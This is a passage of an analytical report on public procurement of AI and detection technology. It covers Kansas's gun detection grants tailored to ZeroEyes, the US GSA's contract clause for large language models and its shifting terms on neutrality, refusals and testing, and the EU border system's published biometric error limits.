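Two criteria required the vendor to follow recognised information security standards (ISO 27001 and SOC 2) and barred it from collecting or selling biometric or personal data. These are reasonable protections for children on camera, but they do not affect whether the software detects a gun.

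The vendor also had to run a constantly monitored operations centre with "highly trained analysts". This requirement bears on performance because analysts can reject false alarms, such as an umbrella that the software mistook for a rifle, but the bill didn't say how often they had to be right. In Clute, Texas, in 2023, the software flagged a shadowy blob, and a ZeroEyes employee confirmed it as a gun. The school went into lockdown and children hid.

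Another criterion required the company to develop its software in the United States without third-party or open-source data. A buyer might worry that outsiders could tamper with public data, but the rule could make the software less accurate, since software usually learns better from more varied pictures.

The software also had to have a patent covering a training database of real video frames of guns in relevant settings. Training on such frames probably helps, but a patent shows only that an examiner found the invention new. A competitor with an equally good database and no patent would not have qualified.

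Use in at least 30 states is some evidence of experience, but it counts states instead of schools. A company with one customer in each of 30 states would have qualified. ZeroEyes' competitor Omnilert did not, even though it was in hundreds of schools, including Baltimore County's, where it monitored 7,500 cameras. Jason Stoddard, who chairs a national council of school safety directors, called the Kansas bill, and this requirement in particular, "probably the most egregious thing that I have ever read" in legislation.

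The most technical criterion was that the software recognise three broad classes of gun, divided into 300 or more subclasses, and detect 2,000 or more "permutations". Software could recognise that many kinds of gun and still miss half the guns that people carried past a camera. Police might want to know whether an intruder has a rifle or a pistol, but that takes far fewer than 300 categories.

The bill set no minimum share of guns detected, no limit on false alerts and no maximum delay.

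### The federal anti-terrorism designation

The remaining criterion was designation as "qualified anti-terrorism technology" under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law. The law limits the liability of companies that sell such technology if people sue after a terrorist attack, and it also protects their customers, although the designation's name suggests that the government has tested the product. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo described the designation as liability protection in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*.

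The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the scheme. Applicants describe their technology, answer questions about its effectiveness and their insurance, and supply the data. DHS reviews the application, so a designation means that officials have looked at some evidence. But DHS says in its *FAQs* that it does not receive samples of the technology and has adopted no standards for judging it. It also says that neither designation nor the higher level, certification, is an endorsement.

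Products still on trial can receive a lower level, which protects the company while it collects more evidence that its product works. ZeroEyes (2022) announced that it had received the lower level in May 2022, and it later obtained full designation. The 2024 Kansas bill didn't specify a level, so a product still on trial could arguably have met the requirement.

Omnilert had applied for SAFETY Act designation but did not yet have it when Kansas legislators voted. It received full designation in March 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Omnilert’s AI gun detection receives full SAFETY Act designation* (2025). Seven months later, after a false alert from gun detection software, armed police handcuffed a Baltimore County high school student who had put an empty crisp packet in his pocket. Designation did not prevent the error, whatever part the software and the people handling the alert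 each played.

### The other states

By May 2024, ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company that qualified under laws passed in Michigan and Utah in 2023 and bills passed in Florida and Iowa. Missouri's legislature had just approved $2.5 million in matching grants for software with the federal designation. Florida's legislation covered schools in only two counties and cost about $929,000.

Competitors and some legislators opposed requiring the designation. Iowa gave vendors until July 2025 to obtain it. Ross Wilburn, a Democrat in the Iowa House, objected that Congress had meant the designation as an incentive to develop technology, not as an advantage for one company. Newsday (2024) reported that amendments removed the requirement from bills in Colorado and Wisconsin.

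Utah's board of education did hold a competition, through a request for proposals. It awarded a $3 million contract to Aegix, which Security Magazine's *Utah schools granted $3M for AI gun protection technology* (2023) describes as ZeroEyes' exclusive reseller in the state. A competition gives a buyer little choice if the law behind it has already excluded most products.

Asked about these laws, Alaimo said, "We're not paying legislators to write us into their bills," and added that legislators who chose such terms were doing their homework. His denial leaves open whether the company supplied the criteria without paying anyone to adopt them. In Kansas, Carpenter traced the required features to ZeroEyes' presentation and website. Nobody has published a draft showing who wrote the wording.

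### The veto

On 15 May 2024 Governor Laura Kelly signed the school budget but used her line-item veto under the state constitution to strike out the software clause, leaving the $5 million in place. She wrote that the clause would turn the grants into "a no-bid contract by inserting requirements that eliminate nearly all potential competition". She also wanted districts to be free to spend the money on what they needed most, such as security staff or better communications.

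Kelly called the aim of the clause laudable and didn't discuss whether the software worked. Her objection resembles the usual rules that protect competitors by barring specifications that fit only one product. But those rules mainly bind officials who write tenders, and a legislature can override them. This bill set aside the state's competitive-bidding statute when it ordered the education department to publish a list of qualifying suppliers.

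Carroll said he was disappointed because the company felt the text was "largely based on standards". Of the nine criteria, only the one on information security named recognised technical standards, and those are unrelated to guns.

### The 2025 competition

The legislature tried again in February 2025 with a bill proposing $20 million. The House put $7 million in the budget, the Senate removed it, and negotiators settled on $10 million, to be spent within two years on public schools only, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Office of the Attorney General* (2025). Kelly let it stand because the attorney general would choose the vendor by competition. The new text, in the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 125* (2025), was shorter.

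| Requirement | 2024 bill | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Works with existing cameras | Yes | Yes |
| Federal anti-terrorism designation | Yes | Yes, "fully designated" |
| Monitored operations centre | Yes | Yes, run by the vendor itself |
| US development, no outside data | Yes | Yes |
| Patent | Yes | No |
| Use in 30 states | Yes | No |
| 300 subclasses, 2,000 permutations | Yes | No |
| Information security standards | Yes | No |
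| No biometric or personal data | Yes | No |

The legislature removed three requirements that had kept competitors out. It also removed the two that protected pupils' data.

The attorney general's request for proposals, published in September 2025, finally set performance requirements. The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025) reports that the software had to detect at least 90% of visible, unholstered guns with no more than 5% false positives. The vendor had 60 seconds to validate a detection and 60 seconds to deliver an alert.

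The 90% figure is clear enough to test, but it is unclear from the reporting what the 5% is a share of. If it is a share of images, software that checks one image a second from each of 25 cameras would check 630,000 images in a seven-hour school day and could make 31,500 false detections. If it is a share of alerts, the vendor may send one false alert for every nineteen genuine ones, so a single false alert would break the limit in a school where nobody ever brings a gun.

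Three companies bid by the October deadline: ZeroEyes, Gades Sales of Wichita, and CIS Data Services of Springfield, Missouri. Omnilert did not bid under its own name, though it had said in 2024 that it "would love to bid" and now had the federal designation. The winner had to install the system in schools by the end of December. *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract* (Carpenter, 2025) reported that the state had still not signed a contract in late November. On 12 January 2026, Attorney General Kris Kobach opened the grants and named ZeroEyes as the supplier.

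No published account of the competition mentions a test of any bidder's detection rate, and the timetable left little room for one. When The Beacon asked ZeroEyes in April 2025 how common false alerts were, the company replied that this was not a number "that we put out there" (*Lawmakers OK funding to use AI to spot guns in Kansas schools*, 2025). ZeroEyes could have given the state its figures in confidence, so this policy doesn't justify The Sentinel's doubt that the company could meet the 5% limit. Even then, school boards and parents would have no figure to compare with what happens in their own buildings.

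Schools can't use the grants to choose a different product. The Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program* requires each recipient to arrange its purchase with the "State-selected vendor" and offers up to $500,000 per district, first come, first served. By July 2026 at least three districts had installed ZeroEyes with the money, according to Campus Security Today (2026). One of them, Bonner Springs–Edwardsville, has seven buildings, and at Carroll's 2024 estimate the software would cost it about $46,000 a year. The legislature intends districts to pay for the software themselves once the grants end.

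Most of the flexibility that Kelly defended in 2024 is gone. Senator Pat Pettey, a Democrat, complained that the legislature dropped the general school security grants when it funded gun detection, leaving this programme as the only option.

### The case for strict criteria

ZeroEyes and its supporters have a serious argument. A school cannot easily judge a computer vision system, and a mistake may send armed police towards a child. If schools could spend state money on any start-up with a good demonstration, some would test unfinished products on their pupils. On this view, wide use, a federal review and trained staff are sensible minimum requirements. Alaimo said that legislators who set such terms were "making sure they're getting a vetted technology".

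Some customers are also satisfied. Brian Graham, a school superintendent in New York State, has used ZeroEyes for three years and renewed for three more. The system spotted toy guns, which the company's staff correctly identified as fake, and real guns carried by school police officers. This evidence is useful, but it comes from one district that had no shooting, and Graham could not know about any gun the software missed.

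But the 2024 criteria also excluded Omnilert, which had years of experience in hundreds of schools but did not meet the requirements for the patent, the designation and the number of states. A company could have met all nine criteria with a high rate of false alerts, so they did not guarantee that the product they let in worked well. A state that wanted only experienced vendors could have required, say, two years' use in fifty schools, which both companies might have met, and then compared their results.

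False alerts matter especially because school shootings are rare. IntelliSee acknowledged in its *Technical Proposal* for a later Iowa contract that most schools will never have one. For those schools, the software's main effects are its cost and its false alerts.

Kansas could have measured both missed guns and false alarms before choosing a vendor. Staff could have carried replica guns past the cameras of an empty school a hundred times, in good and bad light, and counted the detections. The bidders could also have run their software for a month on ordinary school days, with the alerts going only to the state's evaluators. The districts that now use ZeroEyes can still do part of this by logging every alert and publishing the number of false ones before they decide whether to renew at their own expense.

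## The US government's standard contract clause for AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can buy from, drafted its terms for AI in public and drew objections from across the industry. In Kansas, by contrast, legislators heard from one vendor at a hearing where its rivals could not speak. During 2026 the GSA published drafts of a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, numbered under its own supplement to the federal buying rules. It took two rounds of written comments, and the final clause took effect on 19 October. Contracting officers insert a standard clause in every contract of a given kind, so it settles, for thousands of purchases, questions that each tender would otherwise answer separately or leave to the vendor.

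### From the March draft to the final text

The first version of the clause dates from January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Public argument began on 6 March, when GSA released a nine-page draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and gave companies two weeks to comment. GSA planned to add the clause to all its Multiple Award Schedule contracts, long-term agreements under which approved vendors sell to agencies. Companies objected. GSA left the clause out of the next update of those contracts and extended the comment deadline to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

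GSA began a more formal second round on 17 June by publishing a revised draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It held listening sessions and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. On 28 September it announced the final text, which contracting officers could use immediately.

The March draft covered all kinds of AI, but the later versions cover only large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a document tool in which an LLM is a material feature, and the model handles government data. The law firm Wiley describes this scope in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026).

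### The order and the memoranda behind the clause

The most disputed terms in GSA's clause come from an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures as one example of the problem. It directs agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is that a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is that it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor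 pays the cost of removing the system.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-26-04 explaining how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their buying procedures, which may explain why GSA hurried out its draft five days before the deadline. An earlier OMB memorandum, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers AI purchases generally, including testing before a contract is awarded. In it, OMB asks agencies to favour American AI, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one vendor.

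GSA's March draft was softer than the order in one respect, requiring only "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles. It was stricter than these sources in other respects. It left out the exception for opinions that the user requests, and it gave the vendor no time to fix a fault before paying removal costs. M-25-22 states a preference on foreign AI, but the draft banned foreign systems altogether, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Few vendors could have certified that they complied, because modern AI software uses shared code from many countries.

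### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The March draft also required vendors to license their AI for any lawful government purpose. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, links the draft to "the government's very public breakup with Anthropic". The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and GSA published its draft a week later.

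The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because the draft is dated February 2026 and GSA may have written the sentence before the dispute reached its peak. Either way, the term would have given every agency that bought through GSA what the Pentagon had demanded for itself.

A good argument for the "lawful Government purpose" standard is that Congress and the courts decide what the government may lawfully do, while no legislature debated a company's usage policy, so an agency shouldn't need a supplier's permission to do its job. But "lawful" covers many uses that legislators have not yet considered, and a vendor may know that its model is too unreliable for some tasks. For instance, a refusal to identify a suspect from a blurred photograph may come from a discretionary policy and still protect the agency from a mistake. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government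 Use of AI* (2026) pointed out that GSA had not defined "lawful Government purpose".

The ban on refusals was also hard to apply. A vendor could switch off a separate filter that blocks certain requests, but much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from its training. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The draft did not explain what would happen when a model refused because of its training.

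The June draft contained neither the lawful-purpose licence nor the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). FedScoop's report on the final text, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), does not mention either term returning.

### The versions compared

| Subject | March draft | June draft and final text |
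|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | June draft dropped this licence |
| Vendor refusals | None based on the vendor's discretionary policies | June draft dropped this ban |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, with DEI named as a dogma | June: a stricter duty, with DEI no longer named. Final: "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
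| Foreign and open models | Ban on all foreign AI and foreign components | June: preference for US models, with checks on foreign ownership according to risk. Final: exemptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Data rights | Government owns its data, the outputs and custom work; vendors may not train on them | June: protection for material the vendor already had. Final: vendors must also delete custom model weights, indexes and caches |
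| Model changes | Notice within 7 days of finding a harmful change; 30 or 15 days' access to a successor model | Same periods in the final text, with a lighter duty where another company retires the model |
| Testing | Government may run its own benchmarks on the live system, and suspend use until the vendor fixes problems | Final: same right to test, and suspension "at any time" |

Pullin and colleagues found that the June draft loosened most terms for vendors but tightened their duty to follow the unbiased AI principles. The final text relaxed that duty but widened the power to suspend.

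### What the commenters asked for

GSA's comment files are far more useful to an outsider than the record in India, where newspapers had to piece together which vendor wanted what. Federal commenters sign their requests and the government publishes them online, so anyone can compare what each commenter asked for with the final wording.

Nvidia, which publishes AI models as well as making chips, objected to the clause's flowdown terms, the duties that a main contractor must pass on to its suppliers. The June draft attached these duties to roles such as developer, operator or integrator, so a company that had released a model for anyone to download could have owed duties to a government it had never dealt with. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Microsoft and Palantir were also worried about how the rule treated open and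 third-party models. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA removed the definitions of the roles, and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data.

That is close to what Nvidia wanted, but others had asked for much the same. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to exempt open developers who don't host services. The contractors' group PSC (2026) called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, and the Business Software Alliance (2026) also asked for changes to the flowdowns.

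The companies got only part of what they sought on foreign control. More than 230 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Google and OpenAI, had signed a July letter urging protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GSA decided that contractors need not pass on its foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose makers publish the weights, the code and the training data. It did not exempt open-weight models whose makers publish only the weights, which include most of the well-known downloadable models. GSA has a reason for the distinction, since the weights alone don't let anyone inspect a model's training.

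Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, made the request that GSA followed most closely. At the July listening session, she proposed a test for which records the government should control even when they contain no document or prompt. The criteria were whether the record exists because of government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether the records reveal this together even if no single one does. For example, a log might show that one office sent 4,000 questions about the same port in a single night. Each entry is trivial, but together they reveal what the office is working on. The final clause defines "Government Usage Context" in nearly the same terms as her test.

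In the first round, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents firms that sell commercial products to the government, asked GSA to leave out incidental use, such as AI embedded in ordinary commercial software, and supporting use, in which AI helps staff prepare a deliverable. The final clause exempts a contractor's internal tools, provided the government doesn't use them and they don't handle government data. But it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, some of which the Coalition would probably have called incidental. In August, the Coalition added in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the phrase "processed by" an LLM was too broad a trigger for the clause.

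The Coalition also argued that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or reveal every intermediate step of its work. The March draft had required summaries of those steps and a rationale whenever the system chose between models. The final text calls for a summary only to the extent that the system records its steps, and GSA concedes that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

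Palantir asked for the most, urging GSA to withdraw the rule on the grounds that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide one. It also objected to answering for other companies' models on its platform. GSA gave Palantir the least of what it wanted, keeping the clause and holding the main contractor responsible, though it limited the contractor's duty in vetting subcontractors to "best efforts". Palantir also claimed that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. This is only partly convincing, because private customers evidently want some of the same protections, even if few vendors offer them by default. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for business buyers, recommends copying the terms on model changes into private contracts.

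PSC had asked GSA to phase the clause in. GSA allowed three weeks between announcing the final text and making it effective.

### Matches and causes

A change that matches a commenter's request may have another cause. When an agency makes a regulation through the formal process, it publishes an explanation that answers the significant comments. GSA hasn't done this for its AI clause, and it said in the memo containing the clause that it did not expect to post a line-by-line comparison of the changes. A spokesperson told Will that GSA was using feedback to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens", clarify definitions and obligations, and make the terms more workable commercially. But GSA has not publicly tied any one change to any one commenter.

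Some of the changes may have come from the president's order and the memoranda rather than from the comments GSA received. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists among the June revisions a written notice and a chance to cure before GSA could terminate a contract for cause. Vendors welcome such a term, but the president's order already required a period to cure. The revisions also replaced the ban on foreign models with a preference for US ones, which was all that M-25-22 had called for.

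The evidence is better for the Tillipman test because the definition's structure is so distinctive. Even so, Will (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026) writes only that the new definition "resembles" Tillipman's comments.

The removal of the lawful-purpose term is the hardest change to explain, and GSA has given no reason for it. Commenters had criticised the term, but by June the government had also been through months of public quarrel over the same words, and either could have prompted the change.

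### Notice and testing when a model changes

Vendors often replace the models underlying their systems, so a buyer who tests a system in March may be using a different one by June. *The urban right to AI*, the paper on AI in public spaces, proposed that cities review a system again after it changes. GSA has written part of that proposal into a contract.

If a vendor identifies a material change that makes a model less truthful, more biased or less well guarded, it must tell the government within seven calendar days. It must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the effects and any harm it found. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so staff may already have relied on the altered model. The vendor also decides whether a change is material, and it has nothing to report if it doesn't check for a decline.

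Before retiring a model, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side. The minimum overlap is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft had the same periods but didn't define "major" or "minor", so a vendor could halve the agency's time by calling a new version minor.

Many contractors sell access to somebody else's model and don't control when it is retired. Under the final text, they only have to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. If an agency had something to compare, a contractor that forwarded the notice promptly would have left it time to do so.

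That condition matters more than the number of days. Suppose a veterans' office uses a model to summarise medical letters. If the office has kept 300 letters with summaries that its own staff have checked, it can run the new model on them in an afternoon and count the omissions. Without such a set, the office can only try a few letters and form an impression, however many days it has.

GSA's strongest tool is the government's right to run its own automated benchmarks on the version of the system that government users have, so the vendor can't choose the version or the questions. In March GSA wrote that contractors "must" supply the tools for these tests, but under the final text they only have to make their best efforts to do so.

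### Whether anyone can check neutrality

The final clause requires vendors to use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. An agency can test part of this by asking a thousand factual questions with settled answers and counting the errors. It can also ask questions that have no reliable answer and count how often the model admits it. But the clause sets no pass mark and requires only reasonable efforts from the vendor, so a poor result would not by itself breach the contract.

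Evaluators usually test neutrality with paired requests. They ask the model to write a short case for a contested policy and then a case against it, and repeat this for, say, 200 policies. If the model refuses 15 requests from one side and 5 from the other, the buyer can ask the vendor to explain the difference. But the result depends on which policies the evaluator picked and whether the two requests in each pair are comparable. If one request is for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism, a refusal may reflect the evidence, and equal treatment would then conflict with the duty to be accurate. Someone has to decide which disputes are political and which are settled, and that decision largely determines what neutrality means in practice.

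The order's ban on *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments is even harder to verify. A model's answers can show that it leans one way, but the lean may come from the mix of text in its training data. To prove intent, a buyer would need the vendor's training records and internal instructions, yet the order directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data.

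The rules mostly accept vendors' own documentation. Under M-26-04, agencies request at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model or system card (a developer's own summary of how it built and tested the model), guidance for users, and a channel for reporting bad answers. They can ask for more, such as details of training and bias tests. GSA's March draft likewise accepted "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". These documents can be informative, and some developers publish long and candid cards, but an agency that relies on them learns only what the vendor chose to measure.

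The government's own benchmarks are the exception, because it can use them to test a model for bias, accuracy, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It could sensibly test for unsolicited content by setting routine tasks, such as summarising a memo on parking, and counting the summaries that include an unrequested opinion. Whoever marks the answers would still have to decide which opinions are "ideological". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but told Will that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared it could become code for refusing to work with vendors whose content officials disliked.

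Under the March draft, the government also owned its benchmarks and had no duty to reveal the data or the method. Secrecy is useful because a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. But a vendor accused of bias could not check the accusation, and a court or newspaper would have to fight for access to do so. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing the method and a sample of the questions while keeping the rest secret.

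### Reactions to the final text

Tillipman greeted the disappearance of most of the "unbiased AI" wording with "Hallelujah". She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the final version a significant improvement. CDT had joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn in a letter against the unbiased AI terms. The Business Software Alliance had asked GSA to limit vendors' duty under those terms to commercially reasonable efforts, so groups that often disagree about technology companies had all objected to the terms. Objections also came from the political right. In March, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had warned that the draft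 would undermine both its own aims and the president's AI policy.

Anex-Ries still saw a risk that an administration could interpret words like "objectivity" broadly and use them to put political pressure on vendors. The risk is real because the order remains in force whatever GSA's clause contains. The clause also still requires vendors to supply, on request, documents and test methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles". GSA has cut the list of those principles from the clause, so vendors have to look them up in the order.

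The power to suspend puts more immediate pressure on vendors. GSA capped what a vendor can owe for removal costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Suspension has no such limit, and GSA no longer ties it to a performance problem. Any customer may stop using a product it dislikes, and most vendors could withstand suspension by one office. But a vendor that feared suspension by most federal agencies at once might soften its AI's answers on sensitive subjects. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because the vendor would make the change before any dispute arose.

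The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, said that several parts could still discourage firms from selling to the government.

### Published, but not yet a regulation

GSA published its draft clause in the Federal Register, received objections from companies and civil liberties groups, and changed the text. The clause is therefore a poor example of the problem Mulligan and Bamberger saw in procurement, where value judgments enter government inside a product, with no public record. The public knows more about how GSA chose these terms than about almost any tender in India or Kansas.

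GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published rules for a whole category of contracts, rather than as a regulation. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026) explains that GSA staff must follow the text of a deviation in place of the published rule. GSA had raised this possibility in its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which asked for comments ahead of "future action (e.g., deviation and/or formal rulemaking)".

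A federal statute normally requires agencies to publish significant procurement rules for comment 60 days before they take effect. GSA arguably served the purpose of that requirement by publishing the June draft four months before the clause took effect. But nobody outside government could comment on the final wording, including the new power to suspend at any time, before contracting officers began to use it. GSA had been much less open in March. It released that draft through the comment process for routine contract updates, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), and the original deadline was two weeks, so few people outside the contracting trade would have heard of it in time.

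GSA can defend using a deviation instead of a formal rule on practical grounds. Agencies were already buying chatbots, the order was more than a year old, and a formal rule could have taken another year. A deviation is also easy to correct if the terms turn out badly.

A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and GSA has set no date for the formal rulemaking that is supposed to follow. Until then, GSA could bring back the lawful-purpose licence or the list of dogmas just as easily, by issuing another memo. Contracts may also differ from the public wording. The March draft let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the terms on data, permitted uses and model changes for an individual order, and the public doesn't normally see the text of such orders.

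## European Union: accuracy limits in law and model contract clauses

The European Union published pass marks for the face and fingerprint matching at its borders in a legal act, more than a year before it signed a contract with a supplier. GSA's clause, by comparison, lets US agencies run their own benchmarks but sets no pass mark. The European Commission has also published model clauses that any public body can use in AI contracts. They specify in detail what a vendor must document and test, but leave the pass marks to the buyer.

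### Error limits at the border

The Entry/Exit System (EES) registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU whenever they enter or leave the Schengen area, the European countries that have dropped checks at their shared borders. Border officers take a facial image and four fingerprints, and the system calculates how long the visitor may stay. A 2017 regulation created the EES and left the biometric details to the European Commission, which set them out in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019). Before adopting the decision, the Commission received an opinion from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, and the agreement of a committee of member states.

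In verification, the software compares a traveller with the one record that should be theirs. In identification, it searches the whole database, for example to find out whether a visitor has already registered under another name. For each task, the decision sets a false-match rate and limits the share of true matches the software may miss at that rate.

| Job | Biometric | False matches | Misses |
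|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fingerprints | 0.05% | Below 0.5% |
| Verification | Face | 0.05% | Below 1% |
| Identification | Fingerprints | 0.1% | Below 1.5% |
| Identification | Face and fingerprints | 0.1% | Below 1% |

If 10,000 impostors each claim to be somebody else in the database, the software may accept up to five of them. At the same setting, if 10,000 honest travellers present their faces, it must wrongly reject fewer than 100. In identification, if officers search for 1,000 people who have never registered, the software may match at most one of them to a stranger, an FPIR of 0.1%. If they search for 1,000 registered people using face and fingerprints together, it must miss fewer than ten, so the TPIR must exceed 99%.

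Fixing both rates stops a vendor from lowering the match threshold to catch more people while falsely matching more of everyone else. India's National Crime Records Bureau had left that possibility open.

Even rates this low produce many errors at a busy border. By July 2026 the EES had logged more than 110 million crossings, according to the French interior ministry, quoted in Biometric Update's *France praises EES performance despite congestion across EU travel hubs* (2026). If each crossing had involved one honest traveller and one face check, software exactly at the limit would have wrongly rejected 1.1 million people. The limits therefore make sense only if an officer rechecks the people the software rejects.

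### What the limits leave out

The decision sets no identification limit for searches by face alone. It allows such searches only for law enforcement, where the software may return up to 400 candidate files. The officer first sees the 200 best matches and can open the rest after confirming that the right person is not among them. If each file belongs to a different person, at least 399 of the 400 belong to the wrong person.

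For searches outside law enforcement, the system must offer at least one setting that meets the performance requirements in a separate Commission decision. It may also offer settings with stricter or looser accuracy requirements. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published limits how accurate a particular search was without knowing which setting the officer used.

There are also no separate limits by sex, age or skin colour. If the software rejected 5% of a group that makes up a tenth of travellers and 0.5% of everybody else, the overall rejection rate would be 0.95% and the software would pass.

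The 2017 regulation also defines FPIR as the share of *returned matches* that belong to the wrong person, whereas engineers normally mean the share of *searches* for unregistered people that return a match. Suppose officers search for 1,000 unregistered people and get one false match, and search for nine registered people and find them all. The usual FPIR is 0.1%, but under the regulation's wording it is 10%, because one of the ten matches is wrong.

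The decision largely resolves this ambiguity by describing how to measure the rate. The operator takes a traveller whose record it knows, removes that record, and then searches for the traveller, so any match is false. Kansas's 5% limit on false positives in gun detection was similarly ambiguous, but the published reports on it described no measuring procedure that could resolve the ambiguity.

### From the decision to the contract

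The buyer was eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large databases for borders and policing. According to the decision's preamble, the agency should base the technical specifications of the EES on the published measures. eu-LISA's *Guide for Candidates* stated that only companies that passed a first selection would receive the full technical specifications for the core of the EES. The reference number of the biometrics tender suggests that it followed the same two-stage procedure. The public can therefore read the legal limits but probably not the document that turned them into contract terms.

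On 16 April 2020 eu-LISA signed a framework contract with the French biometrics firm Idemia, which led the bid, and the Benelux arm of the consultancy Sopra Steria. The two companies were to build the biometric part of the EES and a shared biometric matching system that other EU databases would later use. The contract let eu-LISA place orders as needed, up to €302.55 million, and by September 2021 it had placed 19 orders worth about €100.5 million. eu-LISA gave these figures in *Written questions from MEP Patrick Breyer related to contracts for information systems* (2021), a letter answering a member of the European Parliament.

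IDEMIA Public Security's brochure *BORDERGUARD EU* (2025) states that the company has been "actively engaged in shaping the Smart Borders vision" since 2012 and has tested its technology in real conditions. Other vendors had access too. In June 2017, 55 industry representatives attended a meeting on the shared matching system, according to eu-LISA's *Shared Biometric Matching Service sBMS*, and the agency's feasibility study examined what the market could supply.

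This was ordinary market consultation, and no published evidence shows that Idemia proposed any of the error limits. Sinha criticises Idemia and other digital identity vendors.

An error limit is harder to tailor to one company than a list of features like Kansas's, because any vendor with accurate enough software can meet it. But a limit that only the best algorithm could meet would still shut out other vendors, and the decision does not explain how the Commission arrived at 1% rather than 2%.

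The decision left more room for the vendor's product to influence the rule on photograph quality. For fingerprints, it names a public quality measure from NIST, but for faces it refers to an international standard and leaves the pass mark to the technical specifications. It adds that the algorithm must be "comprehensible" in terms of that standard. In slides on the matching system's face quality algorithm, Blanco (2023) of eu-LISA noted that the agency had relaxed some factors, such as lighting and background, because officers also take pictures outdoors and on trains. He added that the algorithm was "still proprietary". The biometrics researcher Busch (2024) warned in *Biometric Sample Quality* that such tools may predict accuracy well only for their maker's own software and could lock the buyer in. Germany's information security office now leads an open-source alternative, OFIQ, and eu-LISA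 joined the effort to maintain it in 2025.

### Delays and missing results

When the Commission adopted the limits, it expected the EES to start in 2021. Sopra Steria announced that the matching system would hold the fingerprints and facial images of more than 400 million people by 2022. eu-LISA launched the matching system in May 2025, just over five years after signing the contract, and the EES itself on 12 October 2025. Full deployment followed on 10 April 2026, according to the agency's *EES Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026). Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities* reports that many of the delays were blamed on Atos, IBM and Leonardo, the consortium building the core system. Nothing published suggests that the matching software delayed the launch by missing its accuracy limits.

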